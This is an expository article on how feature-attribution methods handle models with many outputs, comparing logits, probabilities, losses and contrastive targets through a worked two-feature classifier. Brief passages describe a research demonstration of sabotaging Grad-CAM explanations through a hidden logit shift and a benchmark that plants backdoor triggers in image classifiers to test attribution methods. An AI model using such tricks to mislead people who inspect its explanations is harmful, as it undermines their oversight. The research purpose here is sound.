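# Feature attribution for models with vector-valued outputs

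## Models with many outputs and how features are attributed

Feature attribution methods explain what a trained machine learning model computes on a particular input. They give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it matters to some quantity computed from the model's output. For images, people usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture. Nearly all of these methods explain a single number. Most models return many numbers, such as a score for each of a thousand object categories, so the user first has to choose the number to explain.

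The choice of output can completely change the attribution. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) applied one attribution method to a photograph of sheep and got two different heat maps. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for the photograph. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. Neither map is wrong, because they explain different outputs, but the "sheep" map alone doesn't show what led to the "cow" prediction. In a second photograph, of two birds, the same classifier gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the visual evidence for "person" lay on the left-hand bird.

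### The model and the explanation target

Write the model as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$, with $n$ features going in and $m$ outputs coming out. The particular input whose output somebody wants to explain is the *explicand*, $x$. The *explanation target* is a function $\gamma$, built from $f$, that returns one number for any input. This vocabulary comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, who treat an attribution method as something that takes a target and an explicand and returns one score per feature. Their stock example of a target is the probability of the predicted class:

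$$\gamma(u) = f_c(u), \qquad c = \arg\max_j f_j(x).$$

The class $c$ comes from the explicand $x$ and stays fixed while the input $u$ varies. An experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows why this matters. Zeiler and Fergus covered different parts of a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the dog's face was hidden and the ball was visible, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". If the target had been the highest probability, whichever class had it, the target would have switched from the dog to the ball partway through, and the resulting map would not have described either class.

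Much of the literature mentions the choice of output only in passing. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) introduces a network with $C$ outputs and then keeps only one of them "for simplicity". *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) defines attribution as a contribution to "a chosen model output" and leaves the choice to the user. The review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, starts from a function with a single real output, so each class of a classifier corresponds to a separate function. These treatments are valid because the mathematics of the methods begins after an output has been chosen.

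A classifier's last layer usually produces one unbounded score per class, the *logit* $z_c$. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

$\gamma$ can be either a logit or a probability, and the two can give different attributions because each probability depends on all the logits. Other models output an *embedding* (also called a representation), a vector whose individual coordinates have no known meaning. Attributing coordinate 17 of an embedding is technically easy, but as Lin and colleagues point out, the result is useless to someone who doesn't know what that coordinate stands for.

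Most of the issues appear in a classifier with two features, $a$ and $b$, and three classes, which is small enough to work through by hand. The explicand is $a = b = 1$. The *baseline*, the reference input that stands for absent features, is $a = b = 0$.

| Class | Logit | Logit at the baseline | Logit at the explicand | Probability at the explicand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z1 = 3a + b | 0 | 4 | about 0.867 |
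| 2 | z2 = 3a − b | 0 | 2 | about 0.117 |
| 3 | z3 = 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.016 |

Feature $a$ raises the first two logits by the same amount, while feature $b$ raises the first and lowers the second. We can't say how important $b$ is until we choose an output.

### Gradient-based methods

The derivative of one output with respect to $n$ features is a list of $n$ numbers, which is the right shape for an attribution. The derivative of all $m$ outputs is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the *Jacobian*. For the two-feature classifier it is

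$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column, $(1, -1, 0)$, fully describes how the logits respond to $b$, but it isn't an importance score. To colour a pixel with it, or rank it against the column $(3, 3, 0)$ for $a$, one must first reduce each column to a number.

The usual reduction is a *vector-Jacobian product*, $v^\top J$, where the vector $v$ holds a chosen weight for each output. This weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows is the gradient of the scalar $v^\top f$. With $v = (1, 0, 0)$ it is $(3, 1)$, the gradient of $z_1$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that deep learning libraries use for training, computes one such product per backward pass without building the full Jacobian, so anyone using a gradient-based method has to choose the scalar before the pass starts. For a classifier with a thousand classes, the gradient for one class takes one backward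 pass and the full Jacobian takes a thousand.

The oldest method still in common use is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance to a class. A deep network is far from linear, so they approximated the class score near the explicand by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives at that point:

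$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For colour images, they took the largest value over the colour channels. Pixels with high saliency need to change least for the class score to change most. The method gives $(3, 1)$ for both $z_1$ and $z_2$, because the absolute value removes the minus sign on $b$ in $z_2$. Two outputs that respond to $b$ in opposite ways therefore get identical maps here. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves saliency maps out of its comparison because the absolute value hides whether evidence is positive or negative.

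Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the feature's value:

$$\text{attribution}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona and colleagues call a derivative alone a *local* attribution, because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a feature. They argue that multiplying it by the input gives a *global* attribution, which describes what the feature contributes relative to a baseline. Their example is a model of future capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, and the first ranks higher. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that the product has an awkward side effect on images, because a pixel with value zero always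 gets attribution zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

Derivatives at a single point also miss effects that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. At the explicand $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both saliency and gradient times input assign nothing to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the explicand:

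$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \gamma\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the flat example the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. This holds in general. For any target that is differentiable almost everywhere,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \gamma(x) - \gamma(x').$$

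The property, called *completeness*, is that the attributions sum to the target's value at the explicand minus its value at the baseline. It is also known as summation to delta or efficiency. For $z_1$, the derivatives are 3 and 1 all along the path and each feature increases by 1, so integrated gradients gives $(3, 1)$. These attributions sum to 4, which matches $z_1$'s increase from 0 to 4.

Completeness also requires a scalar output, because it sets the sum of the scores equal to one number. A single list of scores cannot be complete for all three logits, since the same two scores would have to sum to 4, to 2 and to 0.

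Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. They recommend a baseline on which the target is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier, so that the attributions can be read as dividing the output itself among the features.

SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness of the raw gradient, which is noise. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount invisible to the eye and found that the derivatives of the class score at a pixel swung sharply, although the classification stayed correct throughout. So they average over $N$ noisy copies of the explicand:

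$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \gamma(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

They judged the results by eye because there was no ground truth for the maps. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best, and samples beyond about 50 added little.

Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to an internal layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, computes a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, $A^k$, which preserve the rough layout of the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then add up the weighted grids and keep the positive part:

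$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. To start the backward pass they set the gradient to 1 for the class of interest and to 0 for all others, which is a vector-Jacobian product with $v = (1, 0, 0, \dots)$. They add that the target needn't be a class score at all; any differentiable activation will do, including one for a word in a caption.

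On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that modifies the backward pass, produced nearly identical maps for the two classes on the same photograph. So a method can let the user choose which output to explain and still produce almost the same map for different choices.

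### Perturbation-based methods

The other family of methods removes or alters features, runs the model again and records the change in output. These methods need a scalar only after the forward pass, which returns all $m$ outputs whichever one the user wants to explain. Removing $a$ from the two-feature classifier changes the logits from $(4, 2, 0)$ to $(1, -1, 0)$, a drop of $(3, 3, 0)$. Removing $b$ changes them to $(3, 3, 0)$, a drop of $(1, -1, 0)$. The sign of the drop in a single output shows whether the feature supported that output or worked against it. In a vector of drops the signs can differ, as they do for $b$, which supported the first logit and worked against the second. Such vectors also have no natural order for ranking features by importance. Switching to a different target class requires no new forward passes, because the existing ones already contain the drops for every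 class.

Occlusion is the plainest version:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \gamma(x) - \gamma(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to the baseline}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. For the same positions, they also recorded the total activity of the strongest feature map in the network's top convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded most to text on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

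Occlusion gives $(3, 1)$ on $z_1$, as integrated gradients does. On real images, the result also depends on the size of the patch the user covers at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the maps concentrated on the main subject only with larger patches. Occlusion can also be slow, since every patch needs its own forward pass.

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches, switch random subsets of them off, and record the target on each altered image $u$. They then fit a linear function $g$ of the on-off pattern $u'$, giving more weight $\pi_x(u)$ to altered images that resemble the explicand and charging a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity:

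$$\min_g\ \sum_u \pi_x(u)\,\big(\gamma(u) - g(u')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Squared error compares single numbers, so when a model has several classes, each one is explained separately, according to a footnote in the paper. The paper does this for an image to which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and each class gets a different set of patches. The guitar in the image was acoustic, and explaining the error requires the map for "electric guitar", which traces it to the fretboard.

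SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the target is the payoff. For a set $S$ of known features, let $\nu(S)$ be the expected value of $\gamma$ given that those features take the explicand's values. The attribution of feature $i$ is its average effect on $\nu$ over all the orders in which the features could become known:

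$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big(\nu(S\cup\{i\}) - \nu(S)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. For $z_1$, with absent features set to 0, the payoffs are 0 for no features, 3 for $a$ alone, 1 for $b$ alone and 4 for both. Feature $a$ adds 3 whether it comes first or second, and $b$ adds 1 either way, so the values are $(3, 1)$.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley value has three properties they consider desirable, the first of which is a form of completeness. The Shapley value is a sum of exponentially many terms, so their Kernel SHAP estimates it by a LIME-style regression with specific weights. The scores also depend on the reference. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the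 data. If $a$ and $b$ averaged 0.5 instead of 0, the scores on $z_1$ would be $(1.5, 0.5)$.

RISE, the method behind the sheep and the cow, multiplies the image by random masks $M$ and scores each pixel by the average target over the masks that kept it:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \mathbb{E}\big(\gamma(x\odot M)\,\big|\,M_i = 1\big).$$

These scores are not contributions. If each mask keeps $a$ and $b$ independently with probability one half, RISE gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 3.5 and 2.5 for $z_1$, which sum to 6 rather than 4. For $z_2$, it gives $b$ a positive score of 0.5 even though $b$ lowers $z_2$, because half of the masks that keep $b$ also keep $a$. RISE preserves the ranking within a map, but the sign and the total don't have the same meaning as in integrated gradients.

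Except for RISE, the signed methods that start from a zero reference all give $(3, 1)$. This agreement is largely expected, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that only one attribution of a linear function satisfies completeness, linearity (the attribution of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their attributions) and zero scores for features without any effect. That attribution is the gradient times the difference between explicand and baseline. The logits of the two-feature classifier are therefore a convenient test case, because if a new target built linearly from them gets a different attribution, the change comes from the target and not the method.

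Attribution methods are not guaranteed to give this same answer on real networks. For smooth nonlinear functions, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the difference from it by a quantity that grows with the function's curvature and the number of features, so the bound allows large disagreements for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. Methods can disagree even on a simple nonlinear function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and an explicand of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

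Researchers often use the *deletion test* because there is no agreed right answer to compare attributions against. Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from the explicand, from most to least important according to the attribution, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. An attribution is considered good if the probability falls steeply, which makes the area under the curve small. On the two-feature classifier with $z_1$ as the score, removing $a$ and then $b$ gives 4, 1, 0 and an area of 1.5. The reverse order gives 4, 3, 0 and an area of 2.5, so the ranking in $(3, 1)$ scores better. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, arguing that the score may fall only because the network was never trained on such altered images. The test also needs a scalar to plot. Lin and colleagues call it the evaluation measure and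 choose it separately from the explanation target.

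## Logits, probabilities and losses as the quantity explained

After choosing a class, the user still has to choose which quantity to explain. A class has a logit, a probability and a log-probability, and if it is the correct class, the training loss is also a function of its probability. The choice among these can reverse the ranking of the features, as it does in the two-feature classifier, even though the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attributions for a language model have no fixed meaning until the user has specified five things, the first of which is the score being explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss.

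### Gradients and totals for one class

All the gradients follow from the gradients of the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. So

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c\,\nabla\log p_c.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Its gradient is the negative of the gradient of $\log p_c$, so a positive attribution on the loss marks a feature that lowered the probability of the correct class. If the model misclassifies the explicand, attributions on the loss explain the output for the true class, while attributions on the highest probability explain the output for the predicted class.

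In the two-feature classifier, the gradient of $z_1$ is $(3, 1)$. The average of the three logit gradients, weighted by 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, is about $(2.952, 0.750)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.048, 0.250)$ for $\log p_1$. The ranking has reversed: $a$ matters most to the logit and $b$ matters most to the log-probability. The reason is that $a$ raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 equally, so it only helps class 1 against class 3, which has almost no probability left to lose. Feature $b$ separates class 1 from class 2, its one serious competitor. (The log-probability is in effect a weighted contrast between the class and its competitors.)

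The reversal isn't peculiar to derivatives at a single point. Integrated gradients from the zero baseline give the same order:

| Target | Value at baseline | Value at explicand | Gradient at explicand (a, b) | Integrated gradients (a, b) | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z1 | 0 | 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Probability p1 | 0.333 | 0.867 | (0.041, 0.217) | (0.186, 0.347) | 0.533 |
| Log-probability log p1 | −1.099 | −0.143 | (0.048, 0.250) | (0.358, 0.598) | 0.956 |
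| Loss −log p1 | 1.099 | 0.143 | (−0.048, −0.250) | (−0.358, −0.598) | −0.956 |

The last column gives the total that the attributions for each target must sum to under completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper on integrated gradients, point out that complete attributions are in the units of the score. The attributions for $p_1$ are therefore in units of probability, and $a$ and $b$ together account for a rise of 53 percentage points. The attributions for $\log p_1$ are logarithms of ratios, so one can read them as factors. Feature $a$ multiplied the probability by about 1.43 and $b$ by about 1.82, which together give the 2.6-fold rise from 0.333 to 0.867. The logit's total of 4 has no comparable interpretation, because a logit of 4 can correspond to nearly any probability, depending on the other logits.

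The log-probability also has a drawback here, because its total attribution can differ greatly between two baselines that both give the class practically no chance. Suppose the model gives a class probability 0.9 at the explicand. If the probability at the baseline is 0.001, the attributions on $\log p_c$ must sum to 6.8, and if it is 0.000001, they must sum to 13.7. Attributions on $p_c$ sum to about 0.9 in both cases.

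Attributions on a single logit can miss changes in the class's probability. The logit of class 3 is zero for every input, so every attribution on $z_3$ is zero. But the probability of class 3 falls from 0.333 at the baseline to 0.016 at the explicand, because both features shift probability to the other classes. The gradient of $\log p_3$ is $(-2.952, -0.750)$.

### Saturation

The practical objection to probabilities is that their gradients nearly vanish when the model is confident. The derivative of $p_c$ with respect to its own logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.25 at $p_c = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p_c = 0.999$. The derivative of $\log p_c$ with respect to the same logit is $1-p_c$, which also vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 1. As $p_c$ approaches 0, this derivative approaches 1, while the derivative of $p_c$ vanishes. Tripling both features of the running example raises $p_1$ to 0.998 and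 shrinks the gradient of $\log p_1$ from $(0.048, 0.250)$ to about $(0.00002, 0.005)$, while the gradient of $z_1$ stays at $(3, 1)$.

At any one input, the gradients of $p_c$ and $\log p_c$ differ only by the common factor $p_c$, so they rank the features identically and produce the same heat map after rescaling. This probably explains why *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) found a barely visible difference between the two targets with Grad-CAM. The difference was visible with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the explicand. The factor $p_c$ changes along this path, so the two targets weight its stages differently.

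Small gradients still cause problems when there is noise or when someone compares attributions across inputs. One remedy is to explain the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, which keeps the competition between classes but removes the shrinking factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) considers the log-odds when comparing losses for a related problem, tracing a language model's output to its training documents. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of $\log p_c$ divided by $1-p_c$. On the running example it is $(0.358, 1.881)$, which gives the same ranking as the probability but with values of ordinary size.

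Switching to the logit doesn't remove saturation either, since the layers below the softmax can saturate too. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this in the 2016 paper on Google's Inception network by scaling thirty random photographs from black to full brightness. For most of them, the probability of the top class had flattened by the time the image reached 20% of full brightness. The top class's logit and the activations of intermediate layers also flattened. In one example, the network gave "reflex camera" a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. Blacking out those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.997. A path method such as integrated gradients is therefore useful whichever target it explains.

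### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to logit gradients on more basic grounds. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A classifier's predictions and its training loss depend on the logits only through the softmax probabilities.
2. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the number is $g$, the factor $e^{g}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The number may differ from input to input, so $g$ can be any function of $x$.
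3. A network with logits $z_j(x) + g(x)$ therefore has the same probabilities and the same losses as the original at every input, and the same gradients of both.
4. The gradient of each of its logits is $\nabla z_j + \nabla g$. By choosing $g$, one can reshape this gradient at will.
5. So the gradient of a single logit need not contain any information about how the model tells the classes apart.

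In the running example, setting $g = -3a$ changes the logits to $b$, $-b$ and $-3a$. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so do the attributions on $p_1$ and $\log p_1$. But the gradient of $z_1$ changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, so $a$, which looked three times as important as $b$, now looks irrelevant. With $g = -3a - b$, $z_1$ is zero everywhere, and neither feature gets any credit for a prediction made with 87% confidence.

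Methods without derivatives have the same problem. For instance, a logit's occlusion score changes by the amount that $g$ changes when the feature is removed. The log-probability of class 1 does not have this problem because its gradient weights the logit gradients by $(1-p_1, -p_2, -p_3)$. These weights sum to zero, so any term shared by all the logits cancels.

Steps 1 to 4 are simple algebra. Step 5 also assumes that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on the probabilities it assigns. Someone who wants to know what a particular network computes at its last layer could reasonably reject this assumption and treat two networks with different logits as different. Lerma and Lucas consider this view in their comparison of the two scores, and reply that training doesn't support it. They argue that if the logits were the intended outputs, the loss would compare them with target logits,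 but in practice even loss functions that accept logits first apply a softmax. They also conclude that integrated gradients has to use probabilities, since one of the method's claimed advantages is that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. That conclusion depends on the same assumption, because the two networks compute different functions if their outputs are taken to be the logits.

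Gradients of the loss can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a term $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to a loss function, which changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change its gradient by as much as $m\varepsilon$, an amount that grows without limit as $m$ increases. This problem affects gradients in general, however, and it requires a slightly different model, whereas the logit shift leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

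Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the shift on a real network. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and added to every logit the quantity

$$t = K\sum_k A^k_{00}, \qquad K = 10,$$

where $A^k_{00}$ is the activation in the top left cell of the $k$-th grid in the final pooling layer. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. They then ran Grad-CAM on both. On a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's logit map located the ball. The altered network's logit map highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, and it did so again when they asked for "maze" instead of "soccer ball", and again on a photograph of a dog. The maps computed from probabilities were the same for both networks.

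The corner is a little puzzling, because the version of Grad-CAM defined earlier averages derivatives over each grid, so the shift adds the same amount to the weight of every feature map. That should strengthen the heat map wherever the layer is active, not just in the corner. A version that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell would single out the corner. The argument holds for both versions, since in each the map changes while the classifier's behaviour doesn't.

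Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, because the loss doesn't depend on $t$ and so no error signal passes through the added connection. Lerma and Lucas note that a network trained from scratch with the connection in place would end up with the same weights as one without it. They also raise the possibility of sabotage, since anyone with access to a model repository could discredit a model's explanations without changing its outputs. They offer the experiment as a proof of concept, using a few pictures, one architecture and a shift they built by hand.

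There is some evidence that ordinary networks contain a shared shift that carries information. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits, then added a constant to all the logits before reconstructing. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the shift mainly changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness, though at larger shifts three hockey players also merged into one. Brightening the input photographs shifted this classifier's logits together. Both effects were weaker in a standard classifier. The softmax cancels any shift, so encoding brightness this way doesn't reduce the training loss. Part of a logit's response to a pixel may therefore have nothing to do with the class, but Teterwak and colleagues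 didn't compute attributions, so we can't tell from their results how large that part is.

### Why logit gradients still look sensible

If logit gradients could be anything, it is odd that in standard networks they tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits contain an accidental model of what the data look like. Treat $e^{z_i(x)}$ as proportional to the joint probability density of the input $x$ and the class $i$. (This requires a bounded range of inputs, as pixels have, or the densities may not sum to a finite total.) Bayes' rule then returns the ordinary softmax for the probability of the class given the input. And if all classes are equally common,

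$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x z_i(x).$$

On this reading, the gradient of a logit shows which changes would make the input a more typical member of the class. It answers a question about $p(x \mid i)$, while users of saliency maps usually want to know about $p(i \mid x)$. We can separate the two for class 1 of the running example:

$$\underbrace{(3,\,1)}_{\nabla z_1} \approx \underbrace{(0.048,\,0.250)}_{\nabla\log p_1} + \underbrace{(2.952,\,0.750)}_{\nabla\log\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

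The last term is the gradient of the input's implied log-density, regardless of class. It accounts for nearly all of the importance of $a$, and it is the only term that the shift $g$ changes.

The hypothesis is that logit gradients look sensible because this implicit density happens to resemble the true distribution of the data. To test it, Srinivas and Fleuret needed to make the resemblance better or worse on purpose. They used *score matching*, which fits the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data. For the implicit density, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

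$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 z_i(x)\big) + \tfrac12\,\|\nabla_x z_i(x)\|^2\Big].$$

It is small when real images are near peaks of the density, where the slope is gentle and the surface curves downwards. Computing the trace of the second-derivative matrix takes a lot of computation for images, so they estimated it from the change in the logit when they added a little noise to the input. In practice, the trace fell towards minus infinity during training, and they needed an extra penalty to control it.

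They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. One version had standard training and another had score matching added. A third, "anti-score-matching", pushed the trace up to spoil the density. The fourth penalised only the size of the logit gradients. To check whether the densities had really changed, they generated images by climbing each network's logits from random starting points, and asked a separately trained classifier to recognise the results:

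| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The researchers then tested the explanations by setting the pixels with the smallest logit gradients to the image's mean value and measuring how well accuracy held up. They chose accuracy because a deletion test scored by logits would again measure the implicit density. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and those of the anti-score-matched network did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. But regularised networks may simply tolerate damaged images better, so in a second test the researchers used the gradients from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network. The order was the same, and the gradients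 of the two regularised networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

I find this last result hard to reconcile with the usual reading of a saliency map. A map computed from one network "explained" another network better than that network's own map, as one would expect if the maps mostly describe the data. This result supports Srinivas and Fleuret's advice to avoid logit gradients for interpretation, or to use them only on regularised networks.

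However, the experiments only partly resolve the original puzzle. They show that changing the density changes the gradients, but not that standard networks have a well-aligned density to begin with. The standard network assigned *higher* density to noisy images than to real ones, which is evidence against such alignment. Srinivas and Fleuret say that they can't explain why ordinary training would produce the alignment. They also don't know why the simple gradient penalty, which involves no density modelling, matched or beat score matching. Perhaps smoother gradients are enough, and the density is incidental. The comparison is also sensitive to tuning. In a sweep over the two regularisation strengths, the share of recognised images ranged from about 1% to 86%, and the best setting beat the gradient penalty.

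### Which target works better in practice

Many recent methods explain logits despite the shift argument, mostly because of saturation. *GAUGE* (2026), which classifies from several kinds of data when some are missing, scores its evidence by gradients of the predicted class's logit because a loss gradient may underestimate informative evidence when the model is confident. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's predictions to its components, stops at the logits for a similar reason, and also because any approximation error at the final softmax would spread back through the whole network.

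Logits are also easier to decompose than probabilities. Each logit is a linear function of the last layer, so it can be split into a sum of contributions from the parts of that layer. The softmax is nonlinear, so probabilities can't be split in the same way. For language models, *IG-Lens* (2026) includes the softmax in the path of an integrated-gradients calculation, so that each layer's contributions sum exactly to the change in probability.

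The shift argument doesn't apply to the common case of a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit, because there is no second logit to shift along with it. The logit equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the probability determines it completely. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, compute integrated gradients on this logit to avoid saturation in the sigmoid, which turns the logit into a probability.

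For classifiers with many classes, Lerma and Lucas suggest choosing between logits and probabilities based on the attribution method. They expect Grad-CAM to work better with logits, because it uses gradients at a single point, where the gradients of the probabilities may have vanished. They expect path methods such as integrated gradients to work better with probabilities.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found nearly the opposite. Their benchmark, BackX, creates a known right answer by planting a backdoor. They stamp a trigger pattern on some training images and relabel those images with a target class, so that the trained network predicts that class whenever the trigger is present. They then use an attribution method to explain the target class on stamped images, replace the highest-scoring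 pixels with pixels from the clean originals, and check how often the false prediction survives. They also measure what fraction of the trigger the highest-scoring pixels cover.

They compared logits and probabilities for nine methods on CIFAR-10, a set of traffic-sign images and ImageNet:

| Family | Methods tested | Better target |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maps | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Probability |
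| Gradients at the input | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | Varies; logits locate the trigger better |
| Path integrals | Integrated gradients and three relatives | Logit |

The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that activation maps need the information about competing classes that the softmax adds, while logits preserve more of the evidence for the class itself. They use the choices in the table for the rest of their benchmark, including logits for all the gradient methods.

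A backdoor trigger is an unusual feature because it is a compact pattern that overrides everything else in the image. The evidence for a natural class may be spread out and shared with similar classes, and that is where the logit and the probability should differ most. On ordinary images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) switched its path method from probabilities to logits on three datasets with three classifiers each, and a pixel-replacement score got worse in all nine cases, by 0.129 on average. The paper attributes this to logits saturating and making the gradients unstable, the same fault that *GAUGE* and Popoola and Sheppard find in probabilities.

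## Explaining one output against another

The difference between two logits doesn't change when someone adds the same function to every logit, and it doesn't flatten when the softmax saturates. As an explanation target, it answers a question about a pair of outputs, such as why a classifier chose "beagle" rather than "English foxhound". Researchers call such explanations *contrastive*, and they call the alternative, here the foxhound, the *foil*. For a class $t$ and a foil $s$,

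$$\gamma(u) = z_t(u) - z_s(u) = \log\frac{p_t(u)}{p_s(u)}.$$

Adding the same term $g(u)$ to every logit doesn't change the difference $z_t - z_s$, because $g$ cancels. This difference equals $\log(p_t / p_s)$, since the two probabilities have the same denominator. So the attribution target depends only on the model's probabilities, even though it is computed from logits.

In the two-feature classifier, $z_1 - z_2 = 2b$ and the attribution is $(0, 2)$. Feature $a$ receives zero attribution, even though it dominates the logit of class 1. Classes 1 and 2 are equally likely at the baseline, but class 1 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as class 2 at the explicand. Feature $b$ accounts for all of that change.

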